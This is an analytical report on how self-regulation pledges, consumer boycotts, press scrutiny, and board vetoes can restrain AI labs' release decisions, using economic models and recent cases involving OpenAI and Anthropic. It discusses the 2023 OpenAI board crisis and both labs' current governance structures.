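Self-regulation mostly benefits the firm. At q = 4 the firm's total cost is c/r = 60. If it could not bind itself, the regulator would act immediately and the firm's cost would be (c + k)/r = 100. The regulator gets 120 in either case. People who want the harm to stop are worse off, because the expected delay makes the rule worth a quarter less to them than an immediate one. Campaigners who believe a law is coming therefore have a reason to oppose voluntary pledges. The published version of the paper, Egorov and Harstad (2017), likewise concludes that activism and self-regulation help firms and harm activists when a regulator is active, and have the opposite effects when there is none.

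The White House accord looks like self-regulation under threat, since the labs signed it while the FRONTIER Act was pending in the House of Representatives. But the accord has no penalties, so it probably cost the labs much less than c, and a government that accepted it in place of a law would also get much less than s.

### What a boycott changes

The model also includes an activist group that gains b a year from either kind of regulation. The group can't impose rules, but it can start a boycott. During a boycott, the group loses e a year through organising work and going without the product, and the firm loses h a year in sales. Egorov and Harstad treat the boycott as a war of attrition, in which both sides keep taking losses until one gives up. The firm can end it by self-regulating, and the group can end it by buying the product again. The firm gives in only if the boycott costs it more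 than self-regulation would, so h has to be larger than c.

When there is no regulator, the group keeps spending e a year on its boycott only if the chance of winning is worth it. Winning is worth b/r, where b is the group's yearly benefit from self-regulation and r is the discount rate, so the firm has to give in at a rate of r × e/b. With b = 10, e = 2 and r = 0.05, that is 0.01 a year. Once the group calls off the boycott, the firm has no reason to self-regulate and never does. A campaign therefore makes self-regulation more likely, and no group would run one otherwise.

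With a regulator in the game, the boycott works differently. The firm's rate has to keep the regulator indifferent between acting and waiting, and Egorov and Harstad assume that the regulator doesn't care about the boycott itself. Self-regulation therefore arrives at 0.075 whether or not there is a boycott. The group will still pay for a campaign only if some kind of regulation becomes likelier during it, and the regulator's rate is the only one that can rise. It becomes

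r × [c/k + (c/k + s/q) × e/b]

which is 0.115 with the same numbers.

| | Self-regulation rate | Public regulation rate |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator, during the boycott | 0.01 | – |
| No regulator, after the boycott | 0 | – |
| Regulator, during the boycott | 0.075 | 0.115 |
| Regulator, after the boycott | 0.075 | 0.075 |

The regulator in this model is always indifferent between regulating and waiting, so a boycott gives it no reason of its own to hurry. Its rate of regulation rises during a boycott only because no other rate would keep the campaigners going. Real officials have a more direct reason to act, because they face press coverage and elections. Egorov and Harstad note that if the regulator disliked boycotts, the firm would also self-regulate faster during one.

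A regulator makes campaigns shorter, because the group gives up more readily and either kind of regulation comes sooner. Whether campaigns also succeed more often depends on the parameter values, such as how much of its reputational loss the firm can recover. Suppose the boycott costs the firm h = 6 a year, and the firm recovers an initial reputational loss of 60 if the group gives up. Without a regulator, the boycott succeeds 29 percent of the time. A regulator raises that chance even though the group gives up about five times as readily, since either kind of regulation arrives first 60 percent of the time. If the firm can recover only 5, the regulator lowers the chance of success from 18 to 11 percent.

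Some of the other results are harder to believe. Without a regulator, and with the reputational loss back at 60, doubling the firm's yearly loss from 6 to 12 lowers the boycott's chance of success from 29 to 12 percent. In the model, a firm losing that much holds out only if it expects the group to quit soon. Campaigns over the issues the group cares about most also fail more often, because a group with a lot to win carries on even when the firm is unlikely to give in.

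Egorov and Harstad (2018) argue in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective*, written for a general audience, that boycotts work best in competitive industries, where customers can switch easily and the firm has more to lose. But in their 2015 formulas, both features make a boycott less likely to succeed once it has begun. They help earlier, because a firm with a reputation to lose is more likely to give in before a boycott starts. The game has two other equilibria, one in which the firm gives in immediately and one in which the group does. Egorov and Harstad exclude these because no lasting boycott would occur in them. So the model doesn't settle whether easy switching between chatbots helps a campaign against a lab.

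Real campaigns have taken anywhere from months to years to succeed. In 1995 Shell planned to sink Brent Spar, an old oil storage tank, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace organised a boycott, sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40 percent, and Shell gave in after two months. The Rainforest Action Network needed about four years to change Citigroup's lending to mining and logging companies.

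### When the pledge doesn't last

The model treats self-regulation as irreversible. That is reasonable for a company that has installed cleaner machinery, but less so for a promise that is easy to undo, such as a lab's safety framework. According to Egorov and Harstad (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Nestlé occasionally made minor concessions and then reversed them when it faced boycotts in the 1980s and 1990s over how it marketed baby milk. Governments eventually stepped in, and in 2003 India effectively banned the promotions.

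This report adds the following extension to Egorov and Harstad's model. Suppose a pledge lapses at a rate of x a year. When it does, the firm stops paying c and the game goes back to the start. Public regulation is still permanent.

The firm's side of the calculation doesn't change. The firm pays c a year while the pledge lasts. After the lapse it is back at the start, where its expected total cost is again c/r because it is indifferent between pledging and waiting. Its total cost is therefore the same whether or not the pledge lapses, so the regulator still has to act at r × c/k to keep it indifferent.

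The regulator's side does change. Each year that it waits, it gives up s − q. In return it has a chance, at rate φ, of a pledge that saves it q a year. A permanent pledge would save it q/r in total, but one that lapses at rate x saves it only q/(r + x). Waiting is worthwhile when

φ × q/(r + x) = s − q, which gives **φ = (r + x) × (s − q)/q**

With x = 0, this is the original rate. A flimsier pledge is worth less to the regulator, so pledges have to come more often to keep it waiting. With the same numbers as before (q = 4), the results are:

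| Average life of a pledge | Self-regulation rate | Public regulation rate | Average number of pledges before a law | Average time until a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.075 | 0.075 | – | Half the time, no law ever comes |
| 4 years | 0.45 | 0.075 | 6 | 37 years |
| 2 years | 0.825 | 0.075 | 11 | 35 years |
| 1 year | 1.575 | 0.075 | 21 | 34 years |

If pledges can lapse in the model, public regulation is the only lasting outcome, and it is certain to come eventually. It can take a very long time, though, because each new pledge delays it. For most of the time before the law passes, the lab has a framework that appears serious.

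The people who want the harm to stop get 75 percent of the value of an immediate rule in every row of the table, whether pledges are short-lived or permanent. Short-lived pledges are made more often, which makes up for the time lost between them.

That result depends on the regulator noticing each lapse and renewing its threat immediately. In the extension, a lab is indifferent between keeping its pledge and dropping it, so any delay before officials notice would make dropping it the better choice. The lab would save c a year without facing a higher risk of a law. OpenAI's 30-day notices of changes to its framework help officials notice. But officials also have to recognise that an amendment matters, which can be hard because labs often weaken one rule and strengthen another in the same document.

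Public regulation can also lapse, as the short-lived order against Fable 5 did. A law would be harder to undo than such an order, so the extension applies better to laws.

### Journalists in place of regulators

Campaigners and officials can't react to a careless release they don't know about. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) ask in *Media and responsible AI governance* whether journalists and other commentators could keep AI developers careful. Their model has four groups, and in each group players copy whoever is doing better, as in Han and colleagues' model of voluntary pledges.

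| Player | Careful choice | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentator | Investigates before giving advice | b_I for correct advice | c_I to investigate, c_w for wrong advice |
| User | Follows commentators' advice on whether to adopt a product | b_U from a safe product | May lose from an unsafe one |
| Developer | Builds a safe product | b_P when a user adopts | c_P to make it safe, u if a regulator catches it being unsafe |
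| Regulator | Inspects developers | b_R when a user adopts, plus a reward for catching an unsafe developer | c_R to inspect, plus the cost of punishing |

Commentators can investigate either developers or regulators. A commentator who doesn't investigate has to guess, and is wrong with probability p_w. (The paper also describes p_w as the chance of a correct guess, but its payoffs make sense only if p_w is the chance of a wrong one.)

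Suppose they investigate developers. Press scrutiny can then replace regulation altogether. In that outcome every commentator investigates, users follow the advice, developers build safe products and regulators don't inspect anybody. It is stable if two conditions hold:

c_I < p_w × (b_I + c_w) and c_P < b_P

The first condition is that an investigation costs less than the mistakes it prevents, and the second is that a sale is worth more to the developer than the cost of safety. Regulators stop inspecting because the commentators leave no violations for them to find. Similarly, Egorov and Harstad find that boycotts are fewer and shorter when the regulator is more active.

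Whether commentators investigate depends heavily on the cost of investigating. Suppose guesses are wrong half the time and a commentator loses 1 for wrong advice. An investigation that costs 0.5 is then worthwhile for any positive amount of credit, but one that costs 5 is worthwhile only if correct advice earns more than 9. When investigation is too expensive and credit is low, accurate reporting collapses in the model and unsafe development spreads. A journalist can find out in a few minutes that a chatbot gives bad cooking advice, but finding out whether a lab skipped a test for biological weapons takes inside sources and expert help, and the lab controls most of the evidence.

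Commentators can't replace regulators if they investigate regulators instead of developers. Developers act safely only if the fine u exceeds the cost of safety and regulators gain more from users' trust than they spend on inspections. Press scrutiny then keeps regulators honest, but someone still has to fund them.

Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the four roles, using either four copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o or four of Mistral Large. Each player read a list of all 16 possible outcomes with their payoffs and chose once, without talking to the others. Commentators investigated when the credit for correct advice was high enough, but regulators hardly ever inspected. Developers were very careful when commentators watched them and less reliable when commentators watched the regulators. Users always adopted the product, because in these runs even an unsafe product left them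 slightly better off.

These results mostly agree with the mathematics, but they are weak evidence about people. The players were told their payoffs, so the results mainly show that the players could read them. The prompt was also confusing, because it described the careless option first for the regulator and the developer, but "Option A" in the list of payoffs was always the careful one.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) presents a follow-up model with no regulator. Each user can trust every product, refuse every product, pay for reporting that is right 90 percent of the time, or follow free reporting that is no better than chance. Safe products spread in the model under many conditions, but not when reliable reporting or safety is too expensive.

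Even when press scrutiny works, it comes and goes. In one modelled example, a sale is worth 0.4 to a developer and safety costs 0.2. Safety is then worthwhile for the developer only while more than about 62 percent of users rely on good reporting. But users stop paying for reporting once more than about 88 percent of products are safe, because blind trust then serves them better. Developers start to cut corners, users are harmed and return to the reporting, and the cycle repeats. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a related model that treats trust as checking less often, warns that AI companies can shift growing risks onto their users if incentives don't prevent it.

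The outcome also depends on the starting point. That example cycles when half of developers are safe at the beginning, but when only 45 percent are, it collapses until every developer is unsafe and nobody uses the products. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points with the cost of safety set at 0.1, and 39 percent ended in collapse. When they simulated smaller populations whose members sometimes try something new, the populations recovered even from a complete collapse, so a collapse may not be permanent.

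Reporting has changed what AI companies do. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite a 2024 Vox investigation, which found that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the clauses, but postponing a model would cost the company much more.

The larger problem is that both media models count only harm to the person who uses the product. Users in the models leave an unsafe developer because it hurts them, but an AI system that helps criminals break into hospitals gives an ordinary customer no such reason to leave. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say that covering harm to society would take a substantially different model. For the harms to third parties that matter most in a release decision, press scrutiny has to work through customers' consciences or regulators.

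### How far AI users can boycott

The largest customer campaign against an AI lab so far is QuitGPT, which urges people to cancel ChatGPT. It started after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting President Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. It grew quickly at the end of February 2026, after OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract within hours of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

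*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports the immediate reaction, using app data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. On 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from the day before, and its daily US users fell 13 percent. On 2 March, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

The lasting loss looks much smaller. In Lee's figures, ChatGPT's daily US users were only 2 percent below the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports QuitGPT's claim that 2.5 million people had cancelled, promised to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost under 0.3 percent of its 900 million weekly users. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People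 Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* points out that ordinary competition had done far more damage. ChatGPT's share of the US market for mobile chatbot apps fell from 69 to 45 percent in the year before the boycott.

Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement of its Pentagon contract, and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Much of the criticism came from people who weren't boycotting OpenAI, so the loss of customers may not have been why it made these concessions.

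Egorov and Harstad's requirement that h be larger than c helps explain why a small boycott could win changes to OpenAI's contract. OpenAI kept the contract and changed some of its terms, which cost far less than holding back a model would. If releasing early is worth 3 percent of a year's revenue, a boycott that drives away 1 percent of revenue would have to last three years to cancel the gain. By that measure QuitGPT, which was not trying to delay a release, could not have delayed one.

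Users can easily leave one lab for another. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed chatbot users in late 2025 and found that 82 percent of the 170 who gave full answers used at least two services. They recruited mostly through technology forums, so their respondents probably switch more readily than most people. According to Common Dreams' *'Don't Support Bootlickers': ChatGPT Subscribers Vow Mass Cancellations After Pentagon Deal*, QuitGPT argued that ChatGPT's lead was fragile because many of its users didn't know about the alternatives.

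Easy switching between labs helps when one behaves worse than its rivals, but it doesn't help people who object to the whole race. On 9 September 2026 the AI critic Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argued that the labs were knowingly doing something dangerous without public consent, and quoted an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Joining the boycott means giving up the tools altogether. Egorov and Harstad's model leaves out this difficulty because it treats the activist group as a single player who decides for everyone. Real customers decide individually, and one customer's absence makes no visible difference to the lab. According to earlier research that Egorov and Harstad cite, the heaviest buyers, who could hurt a firm most, also lose most by boycotting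 it.

Some users lose something they value when they switch models, even if they switch to another lab. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analysed posts from Keep4o, a campaign to keep OpenAI's older GPT-4o model available. In 28 percent of the posts that gave reasons, users said nothing else was equivalent.

Keep4o also shows that customers don't always campaign for caution. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes what happened when a Chinese company removed an AI companion service during a change in national rules. To get it back, users organised boycotts, wrote bad reviews, and complained to consumer-protection agencies, journalists and courts. The study did not establish whether this changed officials' decisions. A lab that holds back a popular model for safety reasons could face the same kind of pressure.

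Many Americans worry about AI, and many use it. In a February survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 49 percent used chatbots and 40 percent thought AI would make society worse, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In a later Pew survey, in June, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

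People who worry about AI but keep their subscriptions can still vote. A national poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities in both parties thought the government had not done enough to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. In Egorov and Harstad's model, such opinion raises s, the value that officials put on ending the harm. If s rises from 10 to 14, labs self-regulate at a rate of 0.125 instead of 0.075, even if no one cancels a subscription. But 67 percent of respondents to Pew's February survey lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, more than the 59 percent who lacked confidence in companies. Officials have less to gain from regulating if they expect voters to think they will do it badly.

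Street protests have been small. About a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on 19 November 2026, the day the company listed its shares, according to AFP's *'We don’t want to die': protesters slam Claude creator Anthropic after IPO* (2026). A protest of that size has almost no effect on a lab's sales, so it could influence release decisions only through officials, investors or the lab's staff.

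## A board with the power to veto

Officials, investors and campaigners put pressure on a lab from outside, while a board works from inside and can stop a release outright if it has a veto. In the condition G > p × F + K, K is the cost of overriding the board, so the strength of the veto depends on the size of K.

Three results from economics help explain why K can be smaller than a company's legal documents suggest. Susanne Lohmann (1992) and Henrik Jensen (1997) studied central banks, and Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira (2007) studied the boards of ordinary companies. Lawyers have since made similar arguments about OpenAI and Anthropic, but without formal models, so the lab examples below use invented numbers.

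### Overruling the board at a price

A government that promises low inflation is tempted to break the promise when a burst of cheap credit would raise employment. Workers and firms expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the promise fails. One answer to this commitment problem is to hand control of interest rates to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* models a government that can still overrule the banker but takes a loss whenever it does.

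In a lab, leadership takes the government's role and the board takes the banker's. Suppose leadership loses K = 40 by overruling the board, leaving outside penalties aside. Leadership wants to release a model now, while the board wants ten more months of safety work. If releasing now is worth 30 to leadership, it won't overrule the board, and the refusal stands. If releasing now is worth 100, leadership would overrule the board, so a board that can only say yes or no has to give way.

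A board that can bargain does a little better. In Lohmann's model, the banker expects to be overruled and concedes just enough to avoid it. If leadership would lose 100 from a ten-month delay, or 10 a month, the board can still insist on four months, because leadership would find it worthwhile to overrule only a longer delay.

| Cost of delay to leadership, per month | Gain from releasing ten months early | Delay the board can get |
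|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 10 months |
| 4 | 40 | 10 months |
| 10 | 100 | 4 months |
| 20 | 200 | 2 months |

The veto is therefore weakest when leadership has most to gain, such as when a rival is about to launch. Leadership never overrules the board because the board gives way first, so the board's record doesn't show whether it is powerful or avoids every conflict it would lose.

Lohmann finds that the best override cost is positive but finite. After a severe shock, the banker's strictness can do more harm than good, and the public is better off if the government can overrule the banker. This argument assumes that the government acts for the public. A lab's leadership overrules its board when G is large, and G leaves out the harm to outsiders. A low K helps the public only when the public's interests coincide with the lab's, as they might if defenders urgently needed a new model to stop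 an attack.

One reply is that K, what leadership loses by overruling the board, isn't fixed. Few people would notice if leadership overruled the board about a minor product, but overruling it about a model that directors had called dangerous would bring headlines and perhaps hearings. Suppose that K = 25 + 0.5 × G, which still gives 40 when G is 30. At G = 100, K rises only to 75, so leadership still overrules the board. The board can now hold out against gains of up to 50 instead of 40. If K = 10 + G, K is always greater than G and the board never has to give way. The reply works fully only if K grows at least as fast as G.

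The people paying attention also have to side with the board. When OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, the industry was watching, but most of the people with influence over the company sided with him.

### Replacing the board

Leadership can also get around a veto by changing who holds it. Jensen's *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* models a government that can reverse its own delegation. If the government loses nothing by doing so, appointing a strict central banker has no effect, because everyone expects the government to undo the appointment when strictness becomes inconvenient. The commitment problem has moved from the interest rate to the appointment. People believe the promise more when the government would lose more by reversing the appointment.

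Suppose hospitals and governments would sign contracts worth 120 to a lab if they believed it would hold back its next model until the safeguards were ready. Once they have signed, releasing early brings the lab another 100. Customers who foresee this don't sign, and the lab earns only the 100 from releasing early. The lab would earn 120 if it could commit to waiting, so leadership has a selfish reason to appoint a board that will refuse an early release. But the appointment convinces customers only if replacing the board would cost leadership at least 100. If replacing the directors costs 15, the board can block only releases worth up to 15 to leadership, however strict the directors are.

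By this measure OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members leadership appoints for one-year terms, has almost no power of its own. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) contrasts it with the US Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself with interest on the securities it holds. Caputo suggests that a lab's safety group should have similar protection from dismissal, members whom the board has to ratify, and a budget that doesn't depend on the company's growth. Caputo concedes that these changes would slow a lab down, and they might still fail in a fight like the one at OpenAI.

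### What the board gets to hear

A board can veto a decision only if it knows about it. *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, by Adams and Ferreira, models directors who both advise and monitor the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but directors can use the same information to interfere. A strict board is more likely to interfere, so the chief executive tells it less. Shareholders may therefore be better off with a friendlier board.

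The same thing can happen with releases. Suppose that 30 percent of a lab's planned releases are dangerous and that the chief executive loses 100 for each blocked release. Fully informed directors give advice worth 20 per release, perhaps by spotting a flaw that would have embarrassed the company. If fully informed, a strict board blocks every dangerous release and a friendly board blocks half of them.

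| Board | Value of its advice to the chief executive | Expected cost of telling it everything | Does the chief executive tell it? | Dangerous releases it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 20 | 15 | Yes | Half |
| Strict | 20 | 30 | No | None |

The strict board blocks nothing because it never learns which releases to block. This result depends on a rule that lets a release go ahead unless the board steps in, as at OpenAI. If every release instead needed the approval of an informed board, the chief executive would lose 100 each time they kept quiet, and even the strict board would hear everything.

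A board could also gather its own information. Caputo objects that OpenAI's board relies on information from groups that the chief executive controls. Anthropic can let its trust commission outside reviews of risk reports, which partly addresses this objection. OpenAI's embedded evaluators could also help if they report to directors as freely as to management.

### Five days in November 2023

In 2023, a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's whole business. The directors chose their own successors. They owed a duty to the nonprofit's mission, safe AI that benefits all of humanity, but apparently none to investors. OpenAI had advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses press reports to reconstruct how that board lost control.

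On the morning of 17 November, OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist. At noon, on a video call without Brockman, the other directors told Altman that they had removed him as chief executive and director. Their public statement said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49 percent of the business, had only a few minutes' warning.

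Outsiders may never know exactly why the directors fired Altman. According to press reports, they worried that he was turning research into products too quickly and without telling the board enough. He had also reportedly clashed with Toner over a paper of hers that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's, and there may have been personal friction.

Microsoft publicly promised to work with the new leadership while privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital, another investor, also campaigned for him. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, and one of them answered that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. On 19 November the board named a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft responded by offering Altman, Brockman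 and their colleagues a research team of their own.

The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. The signatories included Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman and now regretted it, and Mira Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive. On 22 November the board agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Sutskever and Murati, whom press reports counted among the more safety-minded leaders, later left and founded rival companies.

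The directors' legal position had been about as strong as a board's can be, since investors could not remove them. But Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and the staff, so the directors could keep control only of a company with almost no employees, and their decision was overturned in five days.

Jensen's model fits the outcome best. OpenAI had promised to put its mission above profit and appointed a board to enforce this, but the promise lasted only until somebody had a strong reason to replace the board. Lohmann's model fits less well, because a board that knew how weak it was would have compromised beforehand. But the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) suggests that these directors misjudged the power of the staff and Microsoft, partly because they were little involved in the daily business.

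The months before the dismissal look more like Adams and Ferreira's model. Directors whose job was to restrain the company's leaders complained that those leaders withheld information from them, and the directors reportedly learned of ChatGPT's launch only afterward. This is only the directors' account, though, and a secretive chief executive might have told a friendly board just as little.

In this episode, the directors tried to remove the head of the company, not to veto a release. This frightened investors and staff far more than postponing one model would have, so a narrower refusal might have met less resistance.

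### OpenAI's board after October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI then proposed making the nonprofit a large shareholder without control. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit, and completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business is now OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of for-profit company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

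The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, then owned 26 percent of OpenAI Group, slightly less than Microsoft, but it appoints every director. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. Fried and Reiter think this power is weak, because the Foundation can choose the replacements.

On safety and security, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. The attorneys general made these arrangements a condition of not objecting to the restructuring, and they could in principle intervene if the committee neglected its job.

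This is a stronger veto than the go/no-go procedure in OpenAI's safety framework suggests, and no shareholder vote can override it. The rest of K has changed less. Investors and engineers can still leave, as they threatened to in 2023, though Fried and Reiter doubt that the present directors will provoke them. OpenAI presumably chose these directors expecting them to behave differently from the old ones. Rivals have also caught up, so withholding an OpenAI model protects the public less than it once did. Because the Foundation owns part of the company, a profitable release also gives its directors more money for the causes they favour.

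The directors' independence from the company is limited too. All but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Altman is on both. This overlap may help information flow, as Adams and Ferreira would expect, but it means that most of the people who would have to stop a release are also responsible for the business. The attorneys general have tied the committee's powers to its earlier practice, which OpenAI has not published in full, so outsiders can't tell how much the committee sees before a release.

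### Anthropic's trust and the vote that can end it

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it set up in 2023. Up to five trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and have no financial stake in the company. The trust owns a single share, which pays nothing but lets it elect a majority of the seven directors. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, four of the five seats were filled in October 2026, by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

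*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the Swiss magazine Bilanz, describes Anthropic's trust as able to stop company decisions. Fried and Reiter found that the trust has no veto over safety matters, unlike OpenAI's Foundation. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's share prospectus states that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them with people willing to order a halt.

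The trust's majority on the board has been weaker than it sounds. In April 2026 one of the trust's four directors was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, as Fried and Reiter note. By 7 October she held a seat that ordinary shareholders fill, but one of the trust's seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). The board then had three directors elected by the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. A release that the trust's directors opposed could therefore have gone ahead on his vote.

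Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, proposes a special share that would give the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, also sits on the committee that nominates directors. According to *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of the prospectus by the news aggregator Head Topics, the trust can fill the seventh seat only with that committee's consent. If the summary is right, the trust controls three seats by itself and needs the founders' cooperation for a majority.

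A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's legal advisers call this a "failsafe" that protects stockholders. The required majority grows over time because the advisers expect the company to need firmer commitments as its technology becomes more powerful. Anthropic has not published the percentage. The blogger loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter and infers that it is in the trust agreement, which is secret.

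A rising threshold is a sensible answer to Lohmann's problem because it makes K grow with the stakes, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether K grows fast enough. The secrecy also reduces the benefit to Anthropic, since in Jensen's model a delegate earns trust for the lab only if others can see that it would be hard to replace. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has not shown publicly that the trust could do anything Anthropic's stockholders dislike.

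It also matters which stockholders can form the majority. Fried and Reiter picture outside investors restraining trustees who have gone too far. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On that reading, the founders, whom the trust is supposed to restrain, could remove the restraint if the staff agreed. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. The founders' special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it.

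### Will the guardians do too little or too much?

Some people expect the pursuit of profit to weaken any board that a lab appoints to protect the public, while others worry more about directors and trustees who are accountable to no one.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the first danger in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They were writing about listed companies whose shareholders care about more than money. Say such a company has 1,000 shares, each worth 100, and a bidder with a dirtier business plan offers 105. The dirty plan would do 50,000 of damage to outsiders. Each shareholder owns one share and counts other people's losses at a tenth of their own. A shareholder deciding alone would weigh 5,000 against a gain of 5 and refuse. But if a single sale has only one chance in 2,000 of deciding the outcome,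 the damage counts for 2.5, so the shareholder sells. The others reason the same way. A board that expects this adopts the dirty plan itself to keep the bidder away.

If the same shareholders voted on the plan instead, they would reject it, because a shareholder's vote brings the gain and the guilt only when it is decisive. Hart and Zingales also discuss ways for a founder to keep a company clean, such as unequal voting rights or a board like a charity's. Anthropic's trust resembles a charity's board, and its prospectus adds unequal voting rights, so no bidder could outvote the founders while their special share exists.

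*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that such defences guard against the wrong people. When the article appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic had no scattered shareholders to fear. They were under pressure from what it calls "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the lab can't do without. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. A charter that takes away a supplier's votes doesn't limit this kind of power. Amazon and Google, for example, hold Anthropic shares that carry almost no votes. But Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and a company with commitments that large has to listen to its suppliers and financiers whether they vote or not.

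One option discussed in the article is to pay staff in shares whose number depends on the lab's safety record. This would be difficult because somebody has to measure safety, and because pay that arrives after three years can't reflect harm that appears after ten. Anthropic's trust could judge the safety record. Another option is for a company to raise money through bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, so that it could pay people in cash instead of shares. Too few investors may want to buy these bonds.

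Fried and Reiter agree that directors of this kind may do too little, but they mainly fear that the directors will do too much. They call these directors "self-appointed mission guardians" who can override investors. A company can't reward them for doing their job well, because nobody can measure the benefit to humanity, and if investors can't dismiss them, nothing restrains their mistakes.

Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their differences in private for about two decades. In July 2021, against Unilever's wishes, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever securities by several US states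 followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company the rights it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, so the directors had hurt investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.

Fried and Reiter put OpenAI in the same category. Its directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, and safety-minded researchers left, so the company may have become less safe. Fried and Reiter predict that few firms will copy OpenAI's design, and that those that appoint guardians will give investors a way to dismiss them, as Anthropic did.

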